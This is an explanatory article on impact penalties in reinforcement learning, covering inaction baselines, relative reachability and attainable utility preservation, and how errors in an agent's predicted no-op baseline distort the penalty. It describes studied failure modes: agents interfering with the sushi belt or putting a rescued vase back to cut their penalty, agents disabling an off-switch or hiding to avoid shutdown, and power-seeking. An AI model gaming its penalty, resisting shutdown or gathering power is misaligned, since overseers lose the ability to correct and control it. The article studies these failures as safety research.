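# Counterfactual baselines predicted by the agent's own model in impact penalties

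## What an impact penalty compares, and why it needs a prediction

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward, so that the agent loses reward for changing the world more than its task requires. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. It is fairly easy to reward an agent for carrying a box across a room, but much harder to specify everything it should leave alone on the way, such as a vase in its path, because the list has no end. An impact penalty avoids the need for such a list by penalizing change in general.

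An impact penalty compares what happened with a baseline, which in most designs is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Because the agent did act, the baseline can't be observed and has to be predicted. The prediction usually comes from the agent's own world model, a learned or given model of what follows from an action. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may be penalized for effects it didn't cause, or not penalized for effects it did.

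### States, values and doing nothing

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so one unit of reward per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

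The value V(s) of a state, for a given reward function, is the most discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from there if it pursued that reward as well as possible. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)]

where E stands for the average over the states that might come next. Value in this sense measures ability. A robot built to sweep floors still has a high value for the goal of making coffee if the coffee machine is full and within reach, and a low one after it has knocked the machine over. Work on impact calls this ability attainable utility.

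The last ingredient is the no-op, written ∅, which means doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

### The general form

The same paper splits an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline and a deviation measure. At each step the agent receives

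r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; bₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state the action led to, bₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d converts the difference between the two states into a number, and λ is a weight. With a suitable weight, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for irreversibly breaking eggs, but the second or two saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that too small a weight leaves the side effects in place, too large a weight stops the agent from doing its job, and the usable range in between can be narrow.

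Once it has acted, the agent observes the task reward and the new state. The baseline is the part it may have to predict.

A baseline is only a point from which to measure distance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from a reference value for judging performance. The distinction matters because doing nothing can turn out badly and still be the right zero point for measuring impact, since the agent did not cause the bad outcome.

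### Two conveyor belts

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which the agent observed and so doesn't need to predict. But this baseline fails as soon as anything in the world changes on its own.

Krakovna and colleagues show this with a toy sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, toward a hungry human who eats it at the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Once the human has eaten, the world differs irreversibly from the starting state, and a penalty that counts lost possibilities penalizes the agent for that. To avoid this penalty, the agent steps into the dish's square and knocks the sushi off the belt. This is called interference, which means stopping a process the agent did not cause, only to reduce its penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering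 Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a formal test for interference, which sets the task reward to zero everywhere. If some policy then scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the present world with the one that would now exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed such a baseline in 2017, based on a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Later work mostly imagines an agent that takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two are not quite the same, since an idle machine can still affect its surroundings.

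The second belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the inaction world, the vase breaks. Suppose the penalty for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one is 2 per step. After the agent rescues the vase, it receives this penalty at every step from the moment the vase breaks in the inaction world, for as long as the real one stays whole. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it still keeps the 50. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting, and here it defeats the purpose of the task.

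Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, addressed this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the agent had taken its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the baseline contains an intact vase and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. The penalty counts each effect once, at the step where the agent also earns the reward, and is zero when the agent does nothing.

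Krakovna and colleagues returned to the inaction baseline in 2020 because of a problem with the stepwise baseline, which they illustrated with another vase example. An agent must open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. With the stepwise baseline, extended by a simulation of the future to catch delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Closing the door does reduce the penalty under the inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house.

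Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but not the task's result, such as the rescued vase. That seems right, but neither inaction baseline distinguishes the two. One proposed repair keeps the inaction baseline and goes on rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, but that gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm if people have since made plans around it. The choice of baseline remains open, though work following *Conservative Agency* has mostly kept the stepwise version. A recent example is *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

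Both inaction baselines must be predicted. For the inaction baseline at step t, the predictor has to simulate t steps of the world without the agent, so the forecast gets longer as the episode goes on. The stepwise baseline requires a forecast of only one step from a state the agent has just observed, or more if the designer wants to account for delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues could ignore the difficulty of prediction in their experiments because they had a perfect model of their gridworlds.

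A designer can also avoid the need for a prediction by assuming that inaction changes nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a no-op that exists only inside the penalty calculation and, by definition, leaves the world exactly as it was. In the paper's single-step setting, the agent's belief about the world after inaction therefore equals its current belief. On the sushi belt, though, this assumption would turn the stepwise baseline into the previous state, so a dish eaten during the step would count as the agent's doing.

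Even an accurate prediction gives a poor baseline if the default action is badly chosen. If the agent is driving along a winding road and the default is a no-op, the baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the baseline too.

### Counting lost possibilities

The deviation measure decides what counts as a difference. Simply asking how hard it is to get back to the baseline state turns out to be too crude: after any irreversible act the answer is "impossible", whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability asks instead how many states have become harder to reach. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

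R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γᴺ]

A state four steps away has reachability 0.66 if γ is 0.9, and an unreachable state has 0. The measure then averages the losses over all states y in the set S:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent observes s but has to predict b. It also has to predict how reachable y is from each state, because that depends on what it could do next. Since the agent is in s, it can test the prediction for s by trying to reach y, but it can't test the prediction for b this way unless the two states are the same.

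Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues in *Conservative Agency*, swaps states for goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, goals other than the task that serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. They can be random, and the set need not contain the goal the designer really cares about. Write Qᵢ for the Q-value under the i-th of them. Then

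Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

In these formulas the baseline is a number for each goal instead of a state. That number is the value of doing nothing now (the no-op) and pursuing the goal afterward. The agent observes the current state and the task reward, and it predicts everything else. The predicted value of the no-op appears in both the penalty and the scale that divides it.

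In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No auxiliary goal is attainable after that, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero and the penalty equals the scale. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never does so if λ is above 1.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, drop the scale and divide by the number of auxiliary goals. They define the penalty with optimal Q-values but note that in practice a learned Q-function replaces the optimal one. Both terms of each difference are therefore estimates of the values in the definition.

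Relative reachability counts only decreases, while AUP counts changes in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate choice, and either option can be used with either measure. For example, suppose two auxiliary goals each have a no-op value of 10, and an action lowers the first to 7 and raises the second to 14. The absolute version averages 3 and 4, for a penalty of 3.5. The decrease-only version averages 3 and 0, for a penalty of 1.5.

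Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for getting better at things. Suppose the designers would switch the agent off if it did nothing. By hiding in the factory, the agent keeps all its attainable utilities higher than they would be if it were off. The absolute version of the penalty counts these increases, but a decrease-only penalty ignores them and so doesn't discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the absolute version also hinders changes people would welcome. Tong and colleagues chose the decrease-only form, averaged over random goals, to penalize only harm to the environment.

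### From side effects to power

The shutdown case is already about power more than about vases. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging optimal value over many reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

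An action seeks more power than another, on this definition, if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average. Put the no-op in the second place and this is the comparison that a penalty on power gains makes:

Change in power = E[Power(state after a)] − E[Power(state after ∅)]

with E now averaging over the states that might follow. After acting, the agent observes which state a led to. It predicts the state after ∅, and it predicts the power of both, since nobody can watch an agent pursue every goal at once.

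The signs of the changes matter more here than in AUP, which adds up their sizes. For the two goals above, the loss of 3 cancels part of the gain of 4, so the average attainable utility rises by 0.5. An action can therefore have a large AUP penalty without changing power. A penalty on power gains would count increases and ignore decreases, the reverse of relative reachability.

### The missing observation

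Before the agent acts, both sides of the comparison are ordinary forecasts. Naiff and Goel call this causal reasoning and reserve the word "counterfactual" for events already in the past. After the agent acts, it can observe the outcome of its action and correct its model against that, but it can't observe what would have happened under the no-op.

Research on harm runs into the same gap. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) links the stepwise comparison to definitions of harm that compare how well off a person is when an AI acts and when it does not. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gap in the notation of potential outcomes, where Yₜ(a) is the outcome that would follow if the agent took action a at time t. The observed outcome is Yₜ(Aₜ), where Aₜ is the action the agent actually took. When Aₜ is not the no-op, Yₜ(∅) is never observed. If the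 agent later returns to a similar state and does nothing, the result is evidence about Yₜ(∅) but not an observation of it. The agent does observe the result of doing nothing at the steps where it does nothing, but the AUP penalty at those steps is zero whatever the model predicts, because it subtracts a number from itself.

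## Ways an agent estimates what inaction would have led to

Researchers have used or proposed five ways to estimate what inaction would have led to: an exact simulator, a learned model of how the world changes, a learned value for the no-op, a record of earlier no-ops, and a probability distribution over worlds in which the AI never started. They differ in how much the designer supplies and how much the agent must learn. The experiments that established impact penalties, from 2018 to 2020, mostly relied on the designer to supply a lot.

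### An exact simulator

The simplest way to estimate what inaction would have led to is to use the program that runs the environment. To get the stepwise inaction baseline, the designer copies the current state, submits a no-op and records the next state. To get the inaction baseline, the designer runs a second copy of the environment from the start using only no-ops. Both baselines are correct as long as the simulator includes everything that would go differently without the agent, which is easy to arrange in a gridworld but impossible in a real kitchen.

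Krakovna and colleagues (2018) used a perfect model to compute the inaction baseline and left computing it without one to later work. Their agent still had to learn which states could be reached from which others. It started by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, and added routes as its own moves revealed them. It could therefore know exactly which state inaction led to and still underestimate what it could have done from there.

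Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration, and scored its behavior from 0 (undesired) to 1 (best). On the sushi belt, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as baseline and close to 1 with either the inaction or the stepwise inaction baseline. On the vase belt, the discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back, and did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. For each penalty, they picked the weight λ that gave the highest score, which the agent could not observe. The results therefore compare the baselines at their best settings, and every prediction of inaction was perfect.

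A single no-op misses delayed effects, such as the breaking of a vase that the agent has just put on the belt. An inaction rollout catches them. The simulator applies no-op after no-op, once from the state the agent reached and once from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two futures. Write I(s) for the state that follows a no-op in s, in a world without chance. The rollout value of s for one goal is then

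RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

Suppose a goal has value 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, γ is 0.9, and the vase will break in two steps if it stays on the belt. The rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 with the vase on the belt and 1 with it off the belt. The difference is 0.81, whereas comparing the two present states would give 0.

### Why inaction rollouts need only a partial model

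Besides the values V, this formula needs only I, the outcome of the no-op in each state. A model that supplies only I is a partial model. Simulating what the agent will actually do requires a complete model, because its policy may choose any action at any step and may lead to states that no-ops alone would never reach. In a gridworld with four moves and a no-op, a table of no-op outcomes has one entry per state, while a complete table has five.

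The saving has a drawback, because the rollout describes an agent that acts once and then does nothing, which few agents do. The agent also needs a way to obtain the values V, and computing them by planning would require the complete model after all.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models and ran rollouts up to the ninth time step, but the AUP planners valued each resulting state using Q-values that another agent had learned. The comparison covered only the end of the rollout, which is simpler than summing over the whole future but misses later effects.

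The AUP planner avoided the unwanted behavior in all five test gridworlds: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. Changing the baseline to the starting state made the planner stop the pallet, and changing it to the inaction baseline made it put the vase back.

### A learned dynamics model

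If no simulator exists, the agent can instead train a model on its own transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state or gives probabilities for several. To estimate what inaction would have led to, the agent enters a no-op, treats the prediction as the new state, and repeats. This works only if the model generalizes from the actions the agent took to the no-ops it did not take, and if errors stay small as each prediction becomes the input to the next.

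None of the founding experiments computed a baseline this way, so the evidence comes from related work. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose world model, a language model with extra training, predicts the next observation for each action the agent is considering. A second model, the critic, rates the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the best rating. The agent scored 66.4% this way, compared with 70.4% when the critic rated the true consequences and about 57% when the agent chose by majority vote.

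That is a small loss, but the conditions were favorable. The model predicted one step at a time, and its training data included 48,000 transitions. The researchers had produced 44% of these for the test by executing actions that the policy had not chosen. An agent that learns only from its own behavior lacks such data.

The remaining gap may partly reflect the predicted state's list of available actions, which was carried over from before the step. When the critic received the true next observation with that outdated list, the score was only 65.3%. A forecast can therefore predict the next observation correctly but miss which actions the agent could take next, and attainable utility depends on those actions.

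*Look Back* (2026) trains world models on counterfactual questions. One version learns from pairs of trajectories in which the agent acts differently but all chance events are the same. This can make the problem easier, because an action's effect may be simple even when the rest of the world is hard to predict, and an impact penalty requires only the effect. But researchers can collect these pairs only in an environment they can run twice with the same chance events. Another version doesn't need the pairs and uses a diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing noise step by step. Both versions are designed to work out which actions deserve credit for a reward, so how they would perform in an impact penalty has not yet been shown.

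### A learned value for the no-op

AUP's baseline is a number for each goal, Q(s, ∅), and an agent can learn that number without an explicit model. After each step from s to s′ under action a, Q-learning makes the update

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Experience goes in, and a table with a number for every goal, state and action comes out. The no-op is one column of that table, and an entry in it changes only when the agent does nothing in that particular state.

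Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty computed from these learned values converges to the true one if there are finitely many states, the learning rates follow a suitable schedule and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In practice, training ends before convergence is guaranteed. Their model-free agent learned Q-values for 30 random goals over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes. Because it had five actions, about a fifth of its random actions were no-ops, which gave it far more experience with inaction than most agents get.

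This agent passed four of the five gridworld tests, including those with the moving vase and the moving pallet. It failed the off-switch test because Q(s, ∅) covers only one step of inaction and so omits the consequences of continuing to do nothing.

A table of Q-values is impractical in a world with billions of states, so in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values. They tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. The agent earns reward for building patterns of gray cells in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells represent everything it should leave alone.

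Training had three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent explored at random. A second network learned from these observations to compress each scene into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, the agent learned Q-values for that reward.
3. The researchers then fixed the Q-network, so the agent could no longer change it, and trained a new policy on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

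They compared the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells (append-still) | 63% | Lower |
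| Build patterns while new cells appear at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% |

The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the arrangement that would exist if the agent had not interfered. The experimenters could compute this second arrangement, but the penalty was calculated without it. The score is therefore an independent check on the penalty's effect. It does not test the accuracy of Q(s, ∅), since a penalty can discourage destruction even when its no-op term is somewhat wrong.

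The quality of the learned values seemed to matter. When Turner and colleagues compressed each scene into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and drew random auxiliary rewards from those, side effects mostly increased. The richer rewards were harder to learn, and the researchers presume the agent learned a worse Q-function as a result. With a one-number summary, task reward fell as the number of training levels grew. They guess that one number couldn't describe all the levels, so the penalty lost meaning.

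Both explanations are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of the error in the Q-values. The penalized agent sometimes learned its task faster than the unpenalized one, and the researchers suspect that the penalty may also have acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that speeds up learning. So some of the benefit may have come from something other than a good estimate of what inaction would have led to.

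They also suggest learning the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) directly. The agent would then estimate one quantity instead of two, with no separate value for the baseline.

### A record of past no-ops

An agent can also remember what happened when it did nothing. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues stored the outcomes of the agent's no-ops and sampled from them when the calculation needed one. Where the agent had not yet tried a no-op, they assumed the state would stay the same.

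The calculation follows two agents, the real one in state s and an imaginary reference agent in state s′, which has taken no-ops since the start. For a possible future task, let N(s) and N(s′) be the number of steps each would need to complete it. The real agent receives an additional reward that depends on the slower of the two:

V(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N(s), N(s′))]

If the human has eaten the sushi in the reference world, no task involving that sushi is possible there, so N(s′) is infinite, the term is zero, and the real agent earns no reward for saving the sushi. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

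The sushi belt shows how much the baseline matters. The figures below are the average number of interference behaviors per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. In the "exact" column, the agent calculated the value of future tasks exactly, while in the "approximate" column it used a small neural network instead.

| Reward for future tasks | Exact values | Approximate values |
|---|---|---|
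| Without a baseline | 1 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| With a baseline | 0 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

Krakovna and colleagues report that the recorded no-ops gave results similar to those with an exact baseline from a model. This is the founding work's most direct comparison of a learned baseline with an exact one, and the result is encouraging but narrow. In the study's other environments, which contain a vase, a box, or boxes and coins, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The assumption that an untried no-op changes nothing is therefore true there, and the approximate agent caused the same number of side effects with the baseline as without it.

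Only the sushi belt environment could reveal errors in the agent's record of what follows inaction, and it is very small. An agent choosing at random among five actions starts about one episode in 125 with three no-ops in a row, and these agents trained for 50,000 episodes. In a larger environment, the record would still have gaps. The predicted baseline would stop at the first gap it reached, leaving the sushi permanently partway along the belt, and the agent would again have a reason to save the sushi.

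### The world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a baseline in which the AI is never turned on, rather than one in which it takes no-ops. They imagine sending the AI's start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Since either could happen, a probability distribution P over possible worlds can be conditioned on either. The baseline is P given ¬X, and the penalty grows with the distance between that distribution and P given X.

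The inputs are a prior distribution over worlds and whatever the AI knows about how they develop. To make the comparison manageable, one version of the penalty describes each world w by a list V_w of the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest gap in probability:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

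where the maximum runs over all worlds w. Another version takes a large set of utility functions and finds the largest change that X makes to the expected value of any of them, which comes close to the later idea behind AUP.

P given ¬X describes what one should believe on learning that the signal failed. It differs from a counterfactual because the failure is also evidence about the gas, the wire and anything that might have disturbed them, and a counterfactual would leave that evidence out. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but note that a counterfactual version may be preferable if the aim is to isolate what the AI causes. They also point out that engineers whose AI failed to start would question their estimate of the odds and probably try again, so the AI might soon be running anyway.

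This baseline depends on the agent's own beliefs more than any of the other four. A running AI has only seen worlds in which the signal got through, so it can't learn the alternative by trying it. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI calculate the penalty R with its own probability module, and they regard its limited foresight as partly helpful. If the AI can't predict some variable, its probabilities for that variable will be similar whether or not the signal got through, so the penalty will leave out small accidental effects, but also any large effects the AI failed to foresee.

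Sometimes the designer can fix the baseline probability by hand. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the choice if the signal fails. In the world without the AI, the chosen stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all the others, so nobody has to predict that probability. The proposal remains theoretical. Krakovna and colleagues remark that "switched off" is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a no-op, which may partly explain why later experiments chose the no-op.

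### Recent uses

The 2025 "self-imagination" agent of Tong and colleagues learns its no-op values online, from the same experience that teaches it the task. It follows AUP in using random auxiliary goals but changes the update:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Entries in the table can only increase. In a deterministic environment, they reach the correct values if they start low enough. In a stochastic environment, one lucky outcome would permanently inflate an entry.

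The test world is a small grid based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and the shortest route may lead through vats, which the agent can smash. On the basic course with nobody inside the vat, the share of vats left standing rose from 0.038 without the penalty to 0.995 with it. On a C-shaped course, the share rose from 0.499 to 0.666.

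When the vat on the basic course held a person, the unpenalized agent freed them in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. The penalty reduced that to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a reward that uses the agent's own Q-values to make the same comparison with the no-op from the trapped person's position, and rescues rose to 99.8%. The agent learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal because it can get stuck in one itself during training.

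The penalty works here, but the prediction it needs is trivial. Neither the trapped person nor anything else moves, so a no-op leaves the state unchanged.

Nayebi defines the no-op as leaving the world unchanged, and adds a guarantee for learned components. In the single-step setting, suppose the learned overall utility is never off by more than ε₁, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε₂. The probability of a safety failure is then at most C · (ε₂ + 4ε₁), where C depends on the weights given to the different safety goals. The bound covers errors in learning the utility, but not the possibility that inaction would have changed something, because the true utility, against which those errors are measured, already assumes it wouldn't.

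*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents, but has separate overseer models score each action against a fallback assumed to be harmless. This reduced ethical violations in text-based games with little loss of reward. The estimate no longer comes from the agent's own model, although someone still has to choose the fallback.

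### How much the successful agents had to predict

Most of these successes provide little evidence about predicted baselines. The experiments with perfect models show which baseline a designer should aim for, but they can't show whether an agent would get the same benefit from its own forecast. The experiments in static worlds also provide little evidence, because the forecast that nothing changes is easy to learn and safe to assume there.

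In the remaining cases, something moved on its own and the agent had to learn what inaction would lead to. Recorded no-ops worked on the sushi belt, and learned Q-values worked with the moving vase and the moving pallet. However, these worlds were small enough for the agent to try doing nothing in almost every state that mattered.

The best evidence that the approach can extend further comes from the SafeLife task with randomly appearing cells, the only one of the four SafeLife tasks that was not static. The agent penalized using a learned comparison with the no-op caused only 39% of the usual side effects there. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state, a fixed baseline, usually earned no reward on that task.

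Nobody ran the same agent with an exact baseline, so it is unknown how close the learned baseline came to one. The game would allow a fairly clean test. A designer could use the simulator to produce the state that follows a no-op, evaluate that state with the trained network, and use the result in place of the learned Q(s, ∅). With the task, auxiliary goal and training procedure held fixed, any change in side effects would come from the prediction of inaction alone.

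## How an error in the baseline changes the penalty

Suppose a designer replaces an agent's learned baseline with an exact one and leaves everything else alone. Simple arithmetic gives the resulting change in the penalty. For one auxiliary goal, let A be the true value of the state the agent's action leads to, and B the true value of the state that doing nothing would have led to. The model estimates them as A + e_A and B + e_B. Here e_B is the baseline error, which is positive if the model overestimates the baseline and negative if it underestimates it. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

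measured difference = (A − B) + (e_A − e_B)

The measured difference is the true difference, plus the error on the action branch, minus the error on the inaction branch. Errors that both branches share cancel. If a model overvalues every state by 50, for example, the difference is still correct. Any error that the branches don't share stays in the difference, and the penalty counts it as an effect of the agent's action.

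*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar identity for physical systems, such as a boat in a current. It estimates the outcome another action would have had by adding the model's predicted difference between the two actions' outcomes to the observed outcome. Apart from a term for chance disturbances, the mean squared error of that estimate is the square of e_A − e_B. A model can therefore predict both outcomes badly and still estimate the difference between them well if its two errors are similar.

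### A vase that the model expects to fall

For example, a goal might have value 10 while a vase is intact and 6 once it is broken. The agent knows both values, so it can only be wrong about what will happen to the vase. The vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing, but the agent's model predicts that it would fall and break. The predicted baseline is therefore 6 instead of 10, a baseline error of −4.

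The effect of the error depends on how the agent gets the value it compares with the baseline. In the general form of the penalty, that value comes from the state the agent actually reached. If the agent walks past the vase, it observes an intact vase worth 10, compares that with the baseline's incorrect prediction of a smashed vase worth 6, and receives an absolute penalty of 4. If it smashes the vase, it observes a value of 6 and receives no penalty. The correct penalties are 0 for walking past and 4 for smashing, so the error has reversed them. Doing nothing also leaves the vase intact and is penalized by 4, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by smashing the vase, which makes the false prediction true.

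Agents respond to this kind of incentive. On Krakovna and colleagues' vase belt, the agent offset its actions under every absolute penalty they combined with the inaction baseline. The broken vase in that baseline was a correct prediction, but the penalty would have been calculated the same way if the prediction had been wrong.

AUP instead predicts both the action branch and the baseline branch. If the model predicts that the vase will fall whatever the agent does, it assigns a value of 6 to walking past as well as to the baseline. Both values are too low by 4, so the errors cancel and walking past correctly gets a penalty of 0. The model also assigns 6 to smashing the vase, which is correct. The action branch then has no error to cancel the baseline error, so smashing the vase also gets a penalty of 0. The agent has no reason to seek out the vase, but the penalty won't stop it from smashing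 the vase if it stands on the shortest path.

Using one model for both branches therefore doesn't guarantee that they have the same errors. The errors cancel for actions that don't affect the vase, and those actions needed no penalty.

### A fall that the model misses

Now suppose the vase will fall, but the model predicts that it will stay on the shelf. The predicted baseline is 10 instead of 6, an error of +4. If the agent compares observed outcomes with this baseline, it loses 4 for letting the vase fall and nothing for catching it, so it has an incentive to interfere. The numbers are the same for the dish on the sushi belt, where interfering is less harmless than catching a vase.

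If the model predicts both branches, the agent neither gains nor loses by interfering. An absolute penalty therefore no longer discourages it from interfering.

The table gives the absolute penalty for each case, with the decrease-only penalty in parentheses.

| What the agent does | Correct penalty | Observed outcome, predicted baseline | Both branches predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model wrongly predicts a fall** | | | |
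| Leaves the vase alone | 0 (0) | 4 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Breaks the vase | 4 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| **The model misses a real fall** | | | |
| Lets the vase fall | 0 (0) | 4 (4) | 0 (0) |
| Catches the vase | 4 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

A decrease-only penalty removes the incentive to break the vase, because an outcome better than the baseline is not penalized. However, the agent still isn't penalized for breaking the vase when the model wrongly predicts that it would break anyway, and it still has an incentive to interfere when the model fails to predict a real fall. For a given estimate of the action branch, an underestimated baseline can only lower a decrease-only penalty, and an overestimated baseline can only raise it. With an absolute penalty, the direction of the change also depends on whether the action raises or lowers the value.

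A penalty on power gains counts only increases, so baseline errors have the opposite effects. An underestimated baseline makes ordinary behavior look like a gain in power, and the agent can reduce the penalty by giving up abilities it would otherwise have kept. An overestimated baseline hides real gains. For example, if an action raises the agent's power from 10 to 14 and the model wrongly predicts that inaction would also have led to 14, the measured gain is 0.

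The decrease-only form looks better on the vase example, but it may not deter an agent from disabling its off-switch, a problem unrelated to prediction. Krakovna and colleagues also tested penalties in a gridworld where the agent can disable the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents with decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility did so, while agents with absolute versions did not. A designer who adopts decrease-only penalties because of baseline errors loses that protection.

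### Random errors favor doing nothing

The vase errors are large and have a definite direction. A learned value function also has many small errors in both directions, and these don't average out in the penalty.

Suppose an action has no true effect, and the error in the difference, e_A − e_B, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An absolute penalty equals the size of the error, so its mean is s · √(2/π), or about 0.80s. A decrease-only penalty is 0 for half of the errors, so its mean is about 0.40s. The penalty for the no-op is still exactly 0 if both branches use the same estimate. So unbiased errors in the values produce a biased penalty, which makes every action except the no-op look harmful.

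Adding auxiliary goals doesn't remove this bias, because AUP takes the absolute value for each goal before adding them up. More goals only make the false penalty vary less between states. For example, if each no-op value is 10 and s is 1, the scaled AUP penalty for a harmless step averages about 0.08. With a weight λ of 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, twelve such steps add up to a penalty of about 0.64, in gridworlds where reaching the goal earns 1.

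A penalty on power gains is less vulnerable to baseline errors because it averages over goals before it discards decreases. With 30 goals and independent errors that each have standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the average is s/√30, and the mean false penalty falls from 0.40s to about 0.07s. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because if the model wrongly predicts a broken vase, the mistake affects every goal that involves the vase.

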